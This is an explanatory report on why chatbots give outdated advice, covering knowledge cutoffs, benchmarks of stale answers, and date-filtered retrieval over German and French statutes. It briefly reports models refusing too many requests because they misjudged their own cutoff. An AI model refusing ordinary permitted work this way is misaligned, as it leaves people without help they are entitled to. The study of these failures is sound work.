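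A fairly accurate grader can still give a poor estimate of how many answers are stale if stale answers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them stale. A grader with web search catches 90% of the stale answers but also flags 5% of the current ones because it finds outdated pages. It therefore flags 67 answers as stale, 49 of which are current.

| | Stale | Current | Total |
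|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Passed by the grader | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 6.7% of the answers as stale when only 2% are, and nearly three quarters of its flags are false alarms. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the flagged rate falls only to about 5.9%, a change so small that it could easily be chance. The grader would flag 5% of a chatbot's answers even if none were stale.

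Testers can correct for these errors if they know how often the grader makes them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that uses a set of answers marked by both people and the grader. If *r* is the reported rate, *d* the share of stale answers that the grader catches and *f* the share of current answers that it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

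In the example this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true rate. But the tester has to estimate *f*. If people check 200 current answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7% to 9%. With those limits, the formula gives a true rate anywhere from zero to 4.6%, so the tester couldn't tell whether the chatbot gives no outdated answers or more than twice as many as it really does.

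*f* may also differ between chatbots, for example if only one cites its sources. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore says that testers need a good reason to apply one correction to several models. It also says that a small remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly tied.

It would take less work to have people read only the 67 flagged answers. They would confirm 18 as stale and discard the rest, giving an estimated stale rate of 1.8% after reading about a fifteenth of the answers. This estimate is a minimum because it leaves out the two stale answers that the grader passed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used a similar method in its voting audit.

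### Costs and limits

Building a dated test can be cheap. Sobhani and colleagues spent about $1,100 on AI models to build TIDE and run their tests, not counting the time of 13 student volunteers and two customs experts. Keeping a test up to date is harder, as the end of *RealTime QA*'s updates suggests. TIDE's documents stop in 2025, and its makers plan periodic updates. Without them, its dated questions will remain valid, but it will not test whether a chatbot knows the newest rules.

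Refreshing a test makes its scores harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues ran their questions on six days in January 2026, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 30.1% on the first day and 41.6% on the second. They attribute such swings to search engines, which only sometimes showed the answer in a snippet. If a developer had released an update between those two days, the gain could have been mistaken for an effect of the update.

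To compare two models fairly, testers should run both on the same version of the test on the same day. This becomes impossible once a company withdraws the older model. Testers can keep a fixed set of dated questions in every version so that scores can be compared across versions, but models may learn those questions in training, so a rising score on them could partly reflect memorization.

The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Zhou and colleagues raised the score of one model, Qwen3-235B, from 16.0% to 30.6% by changing only its instructions. The final instructions told it to distinguish dates in its search results from today's date. Using such instructions in a test could make a product look more up to date than it is for its users, so testers who want to know what users receive should keep the product's own instructions.

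A short test also catches few changes. If 10% of the contacts on a list of 200 change each year, only about five will change in three months. A chatbot that gives the new contact in all five cases could still be giving stale answers for up to 45% of changed contacts, at the 95% confidence level. Asking each question 100 times would not help much, because the test would still cover only five changes. Testers can add changes from other countries or earlier years, but a chatbot is more likely to have learned the earlier changes in training.

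Contacts are the hardest facts to keep current because no official gazette publishes changes to phone numbers. A tester can compare a number with the one on the organisation's website, but only a call shows whether it works and who answers. Calling all 200 contacts every three months takes 800 calls a year, and test calls to a crisis line take up time that counsellors need for callers. It is better to ask the organisation's office to confirm the number, and to call the helpline only if nobody replies.

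Even regular calls leave gaps in the record. If a number works on 1 March but fails on 1 June, it stopped working at some unknown point in between. If a chatbot gave out that number in April, the tester can't fairly mark the answer right or wrong unless the organisation can say when the line closed.

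## What does a knowledge cutoff tell you about an answer?

Few users or developers have a dated test for the question they care about. They usually have only the knowledge cutoff that the model's developer publishes. If that date is June 2026, a model working closed-book has probably learned nothing about an unannounced change in August. But the date doesn't show that the model knows about a change in May, or that it will give the new rule if it has read about both versions.

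### The age of a model's information

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, so the model's newest information was two months old at release. The company says it will not retire the model before 1 September 2027, when that information will be fourteen months old. If people use the model evenly over that year, the information will be eight months old on average when they use it.

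The table gives the cutoffs that developers state for several models. The sources are Anthropic's *Models overview*, *Claude Fable 5* and *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*; and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*. The gap is the time from the end of the stated cutoff month to early December 2026.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 5 months |
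| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, some subjects | March 2026 | 8 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 16 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, other subjects | January 2025 | 22 months |

The newer Claude Fable 5.2 has the same June cutoff as Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic. All of these cutoffs fall before 988's option for LGBTQ young people returned on 30 September and the time limit for British employment tribunals changed on 1 October 2026.

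The American Heart Association published new choking advice in October 2025, after Haiku 4.5's training data ended, so a chatbot that still runs on that model would have to get the advice from somewhere else. The advice appeared before the cutoffs of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The published dates aren't enough to tell whether Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge covers it, because Google DeepMind warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, which it doesn't name and which could include medicine.

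Models can stay in service long after their knowledge cutoff. Claude Fable 5 will remain available until at least 9 June 2027, when its information will be more than sixteen months old. People who use a model through another company's chatbot may not know which model it is, and so can't look up its cutoff.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Even a model with a recent cutoff may have learned mostly from old pages. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer states from the **effective cutoff** for a particular source, such as Wikipedia or a tax code. The effective cutoff is the date of the version that most closely matches the model's knowledge. In the paper's example, someone relies on a model for tax advice because its stated cutoff is 2023, but its effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022.

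To measure effective cutoffs, the team collected a monthly version of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They then calculated each model's perplexity on every version, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Text that resembles the training data gets a low perplexity, so the month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

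The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions of Wikipedia articles from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in it were versions from before 2023.

Most of the old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. A new release of the archive contains many old pages, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters often miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so an old version could appear many times in the training data, while the newest usually appeared once.

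Repetition can also favour current text. The developers of the Pile, another training dataset, deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it had an effective cutoff of exactly that month. A model trained on the same data without the extra copies had an earlier effective cutoff.

These models are old, and perplexity measures how familiar a text is, not whether the model answers questions correctly. But the same imbalance should affect advice. Suppose that a rule applied for *L* months and then changed *t* months before a model's cutoff. If websites publish pages about the rule at a steady rate and never remove them, the share of pages with the new rule is

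*t* / (*L* + *t*).

If a rule lasted ten years and changed eight months before the cutoff, the new rule's share of the training text would be 8/128, or about 6%. Its share would not reach half until it had also been in force for ten years. But a change may bring a burst of news coverage, and developers can give recent pages more weight, so the true share could be much higher. These effects would raise the share less for a change to a county's eviction procedure than for a change to national first-aid advice.

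### How well do stated cutoffs match what models know?

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. It scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's average score fell sharply.

OpenAI gave July 2024 as the cutoff of its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. It declined to answer only 32% of the questions after that date, although it was instructed to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. It usually answered the other 68% incorrectly, which is worse for a user than a refusal.

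Claude Sonnet 4 had a stated cutoff of January 2025. It averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop, close to the stated cutoff, is better evidence about Claude than the first, because models from nine companies show a drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop marks the end of an early phase of training, after which the developer added less data, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase within a week of each other. The questions may have become harder then, or the web data that all the companies use may have become thinner.

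A newer test, *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), covers models that people use now. It has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about financial facts that became public that month. For each model, the researchers fitted a line that starts high, declines steadily and then stays low, and they recorded the first month at the low level.

Claude Haiku 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026. Its accuracy began to fall for facts from October 2025 and reached the low level for facts from June 2026. On the fitted line, half of its advantage on older facts was gone by February, four months before the stated cutoff. The model did no better on events from June than on events from later months, so the stated cutoff did not mean that it was reliable on June events.

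The month also depended on the subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 for market prices, in June for news about industries, and in August for economic data and government policy. The August date suggests that some of its knowledge extended past its stated cutoff. The same seems true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a stated cutoff of 16 February 2026 but did not reach its low level until June. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warned that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. The release date is the only firm limit, and even that fails if the developer later adds new facts to the instructions placed before each question.

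Anthropic publishes two dates for some models. Haiku 4.5's training data ended in July 2025, but its cutoff for "reliable" knowledge is February 2025. Li and colleagues found that the model's accuracy dropped from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, which fits the earlier date. However, when they repeated the analysis on resampled questions, 90% of the estimated dates fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

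An accuracy of 37.0% is also low for the last month of reliable knowledge. Each question had four options, so if a model has learned a fraction *k* of the answers and picks at random for the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. At 37.0%, *k* is 16%. This probably understates how much the model had learned about major news, because many of the questions were about movements in individual share prices, which few people write about. A shelter's new phone number is more like a share price than major news, because it may appear on only a few pages.

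### Models that know the new fact and give the old one

The tests so far measure whether a model has learned a fact at all. A model can also learn two versions of a fact and give the wrong one. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *When Facts Change*, using a benchmark called evolveQA. They collected facts that had changed from three time-stamped sources: Amazon's announcements about its AWS cloud services, Microsoft's updates to Azure, its own cloud service, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) reports on disease outbreaks. They tested twelve models and counted a fact as current for a model only if the source had published it before that model's cutoff, so no model could fail just because a change came too late.

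The team compared these questions with others from the same sources about facts that had not changed. On open questions, accuracy was 6 to 31 percentage points lower for changed facts in the AWS and WHO sets, and up to 27 points lower in the Azure set. The table gives results, in per cent, for GPT-5-mini, which did best on open questions about changed facts.

| Source | Unchanged facts, open question | Changed facts, open question | Changed facts, multiple choice |
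|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 55.4 | 29.6 | 60.0 |
| Azure | 49.8 | 29.5 | 67.6 |
| WHO | 71.4 | 50.6 | 72.9 |

Across the models, between 23% and 54% of the open-ended answers on changed facts were outdated, and outdated answers were more common than answers that had never been right. When models wrote an outdated answer, they picked the current one on the multiple-choice version of the same question in an average of 32% of cases for WHO, 41% for Azure and 45% for AWS. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the new fact but failed to recall it without a prompt.

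The model probably knew the new fact in some cases, but it may have guessed correctly in others. If each question had four options, a model that guessed would pick the current answer 25% of the time, not far below the 32% for WHO. But the options often included the old answer, and a model that knew only the old answer would tend to choose it instead of guessing. The share of cases in which the model knew the new fact is therefore hard to estimate.

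Some of the changes also added to an earlier answer without making it wrong, such as a new way for a service to do something. On multiple-choice questions where the new fact replaced the old one and the old one was among the options, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy was about 15 points lower than on the full AWS and WHO sets. A new deadline or phone number usually replaces the old one.

Chatbot users mostly ask open questions, such as how a tenant can object to a notice. A developer who tests a model only with multiple-choice questions will therefore overestimate how often it gives users the current rule. The models in this study had cutoffs in 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to today's models.

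### Revised medical verdicts

*Facts Fade Fast* includes a medical test, MedChangeQA, based on conclusions from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 received a different verdict in a later review. One was whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers wanted better studies before deciding. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and the drugs encourage resistant bacteria.

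The eight models had to say whether the evidence supported a treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. They gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers. A model choosing at random among the three verdicts would give the outdated one 33% of the time, so this is not strong evidence that models remember old medicine. Comparing scores under the old and new answer keys also gives a mixed result. Six models scored higher with the old key, by 0.2 to 4.8 points, and two scored higher with the new one, by 2.9 and 7.4 points.

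Better evidence comes from the training data of OLMo 2, one of the few models whose developers publish all of it. The researchers counted how often the title of each Cochrane review of medical evidence appeared there. Titles of older reviews tended to appear more often because other websites and papers had had longer to mention them. Cheng and colleagues found the same imbalance with Wikipedia.

Models can also favour the newer version when the older one applies. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models about current clinical guidelines and then changed the year in the question so that an earlier guideline applied. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on the earlier guidelines as on the current ones. A patient who asks whether treatment in an earlier year followed the guideline of the time could therefore get an answer based on the current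 one. The same kind of model gives other patients outdated answers, and its cutoff can't show which mistake to expect.

### When a model has the wrong date

To choose between an old rule and a new one, a model also needs today's date. Suppose a worker in Britain writes on 3 October 2026, "I was dismissed yesterday. How long do I have to claim?" The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff may include the planned rise in the limit from three months to six on 1 October. If the model treats June as the present, it will still answer "three months", which is out of date.

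Most operators can include the date in their instructions, but this may not affect everything the model does. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the present. They asked it what year it was, and had it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". The model was treating the year as past if its next word was "was", and as present or future if it was "is" or "will".

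In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the year at which they switched from the past tense to the present or future was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. Giving models a different year in the prompt changed the year they stated in 94.6% of trials, but changed the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. A model can therefore correctly say that it is December 2026 and still write about 2026 as though it had not happened.

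These were small open models, and nobody has shown that the choice of verb affects the choice of rule. Nakshatri and colleagues also found that adding the current date to a question generally did not help models recall current facts. Naming the exact service and feature helped more, by up to 11 percentage points. In evolveQA, the model had trouble identifying the latest version, which it can't work out from today's date. The date could still help the dismissed worker, whose question depends on a known change with a known start date.

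The cutoffs that models give for themselves can also be wrong. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 gave late 2023 as the end of its training data, but it answered questions well on events up to late 2024, close to xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. A user who asked it about a law amended in mid-2024 could get the right answer, ask how recent the information was, and then discard the answer as too old. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, nearly three years before the date OpenAI stated. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 reports by Simon Willison and Andrej Karpathy of models refusing too many requests because they were wrong about their cutoff.

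### What can retraining fix?

Training a new model on newer data works best for changes that many people wrote about well before the new cutoff. The new choking advice is a good candidate because a major medical body published it more than eight months before Opus 5.5's cutoff. Li and colleagues' results show that such updates do move a model's knowledge forward. Accuracy reached its low level in February 2025 for Haiku 4.5 and in June 2026 for Haiku 5.5. Developers can also repeat current versions of important texts in the training data, as the Pile does with Wikipedia.

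Retraining a model doesn't teach it about changes that come after its new cutoff. The cutoffs of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were five months apart. Suppose a developer kept to that interval and always released a model two months after its cutoff. On average, a change would come two and a half months before the next cutoff, and the release would follow two months later. Users who always had the newest model would still get the old answer for about four and a half months, even if each model perfectly learned every change before its cutoff. That delay is too long for a disconnected crisis line, and the court order that restricted mifepristone in May 2026 lasted only two weeks.

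A model with a newer cutoff can give a stale answer where an older model's answer could be right. For example, 988's option for LGBTQ young people closed in 2025 and has since returned, so a model whose cutoff falls between those two changes could wrongly list it as closed.

A model can get rare local facts wrong even when they changed long before its cutoff. If a women's shelter changes its number and updates only its own website, the new number may appear once in the training data, or not at all if the archive missed the page. The old number may remain in dozens of local directories. Moving the cutoff forward by six months may add the new page to the training data, but it does not remove the old listings.

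Retraining doesn't settle which version a model will use either. By the end of June 2026, the web had news of both the May order on mifepristone and its suspension. A model trained on both has the information it needs but could still give the old answer. In evolveQA, some models wrote the old answer and then picked the current one from a list. Developers would have to train the model to connect each rule with its dates, or give it the current version when the user asks.

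## Does searching the web or a database keep advice current?

Retrieval can give a model the current version of a rule without retraining. It raised accuracy in most of the studies below, and the gains were much larger with databases that record when each version of a rule applied than with web search. But a search can also make a model replace a correct answer with an outdated one, because an outdated page can match a question as well as a current page.

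Suppose a worker in Britain who lost their job on 2 October 2026 asks a chatbot how long they have to claim unfair dismissal. The answer is six months, but a chatbot with a search tool could still say three months for any of these reasons:

1. The model answers from its training and does not search.
2. The search engine returns a copy of a page that it saved before the limit changed.
3. The live page is out of date because nobody has corrected it, and it may not carry a date.
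4. The database holds the old and new versions of the rule, but they look the same to the search.
5. The ranking puts the wrong version first.
6. The model receives the right version and does not use it.

Each failure needs a different remedy. A better ranking, for example, is no use if the model never searches.

### When the model does not search

Chatbots differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 83%. In conversations that users donated to the study, ChatGPT searched less often for health questions than for travel questions, although outdated advice about a treatment can do far more harm than an outdated hotel price.

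Part of the difference comes from the operator's instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini searched for 478 of the 1,000 prompts, instead of 634, when the team gave it the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat. But the model mattered more, since GPT-5.3-chat searched for at most 169 prompts, whichever instructions it had.

Searching more often did not always make the answers more accurate. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its factual accuracy averaged 3.5 out of 5 with search and 2.8 without. Claude averaged 3.3 with search and 3.4 without. However, AI graders gave these scores, and their knowledge may have been too old for them to recognise newer facts.

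The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about news from November 2025, which as far as they knew was after the cutoffs of the five models they tested. They gave a model one point for searching and answering correctly, and usually took one away if it did not search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast ran a search for at least 90% of the questions. These two models averaged 0.83 to 0.85 points on the 117 questions that contained a cue such as a year or the word "latest", but 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest.

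People who need help often leave out such cues. Somebody who asks for "the number of the eating disorders helpline" wants the current number, but nothing in the question indicates that it may have changed. An operator can remove this risk by making the system search for every question about a contact, deadline or medical instruction, instead of leaving the choice to the model. In the same study, Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 questions but answered 38 of those correctly, so its main problem was failing to search. Its instructions limited searches to current information or obscure facts.

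### What the search finds

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, updated with tests from August 2026) tested four models on 288 questions about facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who runs a company. The models answered 61% to 71% of the questions correctly when they could make up to two searches with their built-in tools, and 85% to 91% with a separate pipeline that used Google Search.

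The facts were therefore on the web, and the models could use them once they had them. Kale traced most failures to poorly worded queries and badly chosen sources.

A query can go wrong by leaving out the date. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* found that search agents answering questions about Chinese law rarely put dates in their queries, even though the questions often stated the year. When the researchers trained a small model by rewarding correct answers on law from different periods, it learned to include dates consistently. In ordinary chatbot conversations, Amani and colleagues found that queries became more specific about time with each round of searching, so a chatbot that stops after one round may miss the right version of the law.

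The choice of sources is narrow to begin with. A single query returned an average of 14 pages to ChatGPT, 9 each to Claude and Grok, and 5 to DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube supplied more of ChatGPT's and Grok's results than most other sites but did not appear in Claude's. Nobody has a duty to correct an old Reddit reply or video when a law changes. Official text is no easy alternative on the open web, because search results often cut statutes short or mix them with commentary, according to *Can LLMs Time Travel?*

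An outdated saved copy of a page is easier to deal with than a live page that hasn't been corrected. The system can replace the saved copy by opening the live page before it answers. If the live page is also wrong, opening it makes the mistake look correct, so the system needs a second source.

### Versions that look alike

Many databases search by similarity of meaning. A program turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A common measure of closeness between a question **q** and a passage **v** is the cosine of the angle between them:

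cos(**q**, **v**) = (**q** · **v**) / (|**q**| |**v**|).

Changing "three months" to "six months" in a rule barely changes its embedding, so both versions get almost the same score. Adding a date to the question changes its embedding **q** a little, but rarely enough to separate the two scores.

*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from the UK's Localism Act 2011. The November 2012 and May 2022 versions of one part of the act are each about 105 kilobytes and differ in 4 of 351 lines. A model that receives the wrong version has no sign that a paragraph has been removed.

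The team tested four models on 547 questions about five amended UK acts. With an ordinary similarity search, the models answered 21% to 26% correctly. When the system first identified which document and version the question was about and searched only there, the models answered about 65% to 70% correctly. Adding a stored list of the changes between versions raised this to 68% to 75%.

The gap overstates the benefit to people seeking advice. For 95 of the questions, the model had to list or count the versions in the collection. No passage of law states those answers, and few users would ask for them. Lawyers did not review the questions.

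In a separate test on software manuals, the team compared its graph of documents and versions with a simple filter on each passage's version label. The filter scored 85.5% and the graph 86.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test used only one model, but it suggests that an advice service can get most of the benefit by labelling its passages properly.

### Newer pages and valid rules

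Many systems use a language model to reorder the initial search results, and a recent date can move a page up the list even if its content is no better. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries. They then added a false publication date to every passage and changed nothing else. The last-ranked passage was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier, back to 1926 for the top-ranked passage.

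When the models ranked the passages again, all seven moved those with newer dates towards the top. The average date in the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. The largest single jump was 95 places.

In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025. This reversed 9% to 25% of the choices.

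Preferring the newer of two equally relevant passages is often sensible, so the second result is not in itself a fault. But the date was false, and the models had no way to detect that. Website owners can cause the same error by accident, because correcting a typo often resets the "last updated" line on a page whose advice nobody has checked for years. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were mostly less affected.

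Even an accurate date shows only a page's freshness, meaning how recently somebody published or edited it. Validity depends on whether the rule applies on the governing date. A page from August 2026 that gives the three-month tribunal limit is right for a worker dismissed on 28 September, while a newer page from November that gives only the new limit is wrong for that worker. A section of a statute that nobody has amended since 1998 is old but still valid.

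Ranking documents by date can still help when the question is about the present. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave a system one current and two outdated documents per question and ranked them by both relevance and recency. With accurate dates, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. Without dates, the improvement was small, and wrong dates could put an outdated document first.

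### When the model reads an outdated page

Models often follow a retrieved document even when it is outdated. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms where a once-correct answer had been replaced by a new one. They took the questions that a model answered correctly without documents and asked them again with one outdated document in the prompt. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even though the prompt didn't tell the models to rely on it. When the prompt told them to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

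Even with GPT-5.5, a stronger model, a single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right without one. Each document in these tests was one short statement with nothing to contradict it. A real search returns several pages that may disagree, so outdated pages probably overturn fewer answers in everyday use. But *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information in retrieval, found that adding outdated passages to current ones still lowered accuracy, and that outdated passages alone did more harm than finding nothing relevant.

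When Ahmed and colleagues supplied a current document instead, the four open models they tested followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. Models therefore usually follow the documents they fetch, whether current or outdated. Models in the TIDE customs benchmark similarly followed wrong versions stated in the prompt.

Telling the model when a document stopped applying helps much more than telling it when the document was written. For 50 of the reversals, the team kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was valid on one date but not the other. Given only the dates, the models hardly changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved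 less.

An operator who knows when a rule applied can easily add those dates to the passage's label. The label "applied to dismissals before 1 October 2026" is more useful to the model than "published in 2019".

Part of an answer may not come from the search. Amani and colleagues split chatbots' answers into individual claims and compared them with the pages the search had returned. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in those pages and probably came from training. These unsupported claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy. An answer can therefore cite a current page for a helpline's opening hours but give a years-old phone number from the model's training.

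### Web search and dated statutes in German law

Prior and colleagues compared web search with a database of dated statutes. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 697 questions from pairs of statute versions, covering areas such as tenancy, tax, building and criminal procedure. Two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. In 115 of these, the answer depends on a change made after November 2024, as with the tenant's emailed objection. Another 113 concern a past event governed by an earlier version of one provision. The remaining 84 require several provisions, at least one in an earlier version.

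The models answered in four settings. In the first, they couldn't look anything up. In the second, the GPT and Claude models could search the web as they chose, while a script ran the searches for DeepSeek. The other two settings used a database of German statutes. A program read the date in the question and removed every version not in force on that date. The system then searched the remaining text by similarity in one setting and had the model choose sections from the statute's table of contents in the other.

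The table gives the percentage of answers with a fully correct conclusion.

| Questions | Model | Closed-book | Web search | Date filter and similarity | Date filter and contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after the cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Change after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| Earlier version, one provision | GPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Earlier version, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
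| Earlier version, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Earlier version, several provisions | GPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| Earlier version, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| Earlier version, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

The closed-book scores on changes after the cutoff overstate the models' knowledge. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave fully correct reasoning for any of the 115 questions. GPT-5.1's 40% therefore consists of 46 correct conclusions with faulty or incomplete reasoning.

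The prompt instructed the models to say when they did not have enough information. Claude did this 22 times and GPT-5.1 never did, which partly explains Claude's lower score. These refusals are to Claude's credit, because for a tenant with a deadline, a refusal is safer than a confident answer based on outdated law. Claude was right on about 30% of the questions it did answer.

Web search helped Claude much more than GPT. For changes after the cutoff, Claude with web search relied entirely on the right version of the law in 56% of its answers, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1. With the date filter, both did so in 70% to 75% of answers. On past events, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search than without any search.

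Models using web search also did worse on older events. Prior and colleagues split the questions about past events at 30 October 2014 and scored each conclusion from 0 to 1. With web search, the models averaged 0.20 to 0.24 points lower on the earlier events. The difference was not significant in any other setting.

The researchers suggest that search engines favour fresh pages and so return the current statute. Old versions may also be scarce on the web. Germany has no official public database of past consolidated statutes that a program can read, so the team had to take its versions from buzer.de, a private website. Either problem would lead to current-version errors, but better ranking would correct only the first.

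When the team removed the date filter for some questions and kept the rest of the system, accuracy fell substantially, so having the statutes in a database does not explain the whole gain. The two ways of picking sections did about equally well on changes after the cutoff, so choosing the right period seems to matter more than the search method.

But having the right version is not always enough. DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 39% to 50% with the filter, while Claude Opus 4.5 reached 74% to 81% with the same database. The filter did best on changes after the cutoff, but even there only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning.

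### FiscalQA Pro

Cymbler and colleagues found a much larger effect with questions about French tax law. Their benchmark, FiscalQA Pro, draws on 32,436 versions of tax provisions with start dates from 1938 to 2031. Its main test has 209 questions, each tied to a date, about 33 articles of the general tax code. A French tax professional reviewed the questions.

A program checks the answers for exact values. For example, an answer about the standard rate of corporate income tax in 2018 has to name article 219 and give 33⅓%, within a small rounding tolerance. The main score counts an answer only if both parts are right. Partial credit would have been misleading, because 175 of the 209 questions contain the article number. A model that repeats the number and gives today's rate would get half marks for a wrong answer, and the closed-book models averaged about 50% with partial credit.

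The team tested eleven models. The table shows how often each system supplied the right version and the models' average score, in per cent.

| Setting | Right version supplied | Right article and value |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None supplied | 3.0 |
| Current law only, with the right article | 0 | 2.7 |
| Versioned source, system finds the article | 99 | 98.3 |
| Versioned source, with the right article | 100 | 99.1 |

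The two low scores are partly a result of how the team chose the questions. The team dropped every question that any of the eleven models had answered correctly in four closed-book attempts. It also dropped questions whose answer still appeared in the current text, and only one such question remains in the final set, so a model given only the current law had almost no chance. The 3.0% and 2.7% don't show how often chatbots get French tax wrong, since an ordinary set of questions would include many about rules that have not changed.

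With the same questions, models and articles, changing only which version the system supplied raised the average score from 2.7% to 99.1% (second and fourth rows), so the test design does not guarantee high scores. All eleven models, including fairly small open ones, scored at least 95% when the system had to find the article itself. Leaving out any one article would change the 98.3% average by less than a percentage point.

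The test is easier than most requests for advice. The model has to copy one number from a text, and the question usually names the article to look in. The German questions didn't name the article and asked for a legal conclusion, which probably explains much of the gap between 98% on this test and 83% to 87% in the German study. Outsiders can't rerun the system that scored 98.3% because its search component is proprietary, but the team released the models' answers so others can rescore them.

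### The date filter as an algorithm

The systems in both studies apply the condition that the governing date *g* must fall between a version's start date *s* and its end date *e*. In outline, a date filter works like this:

1. Read the question and work out *g*.
2. Keep each version with *s* ≤ *g* that either has no end date or has *g* ≤ *e*.
3. Rank the remaining passages by how well they match the question.
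4. Give the best matches to the model, along with their dates.

Cymbler and colleagues use a slightly different order. Their system first finds the five most relevant articles, then picks the version of each that was in force on the date in question.

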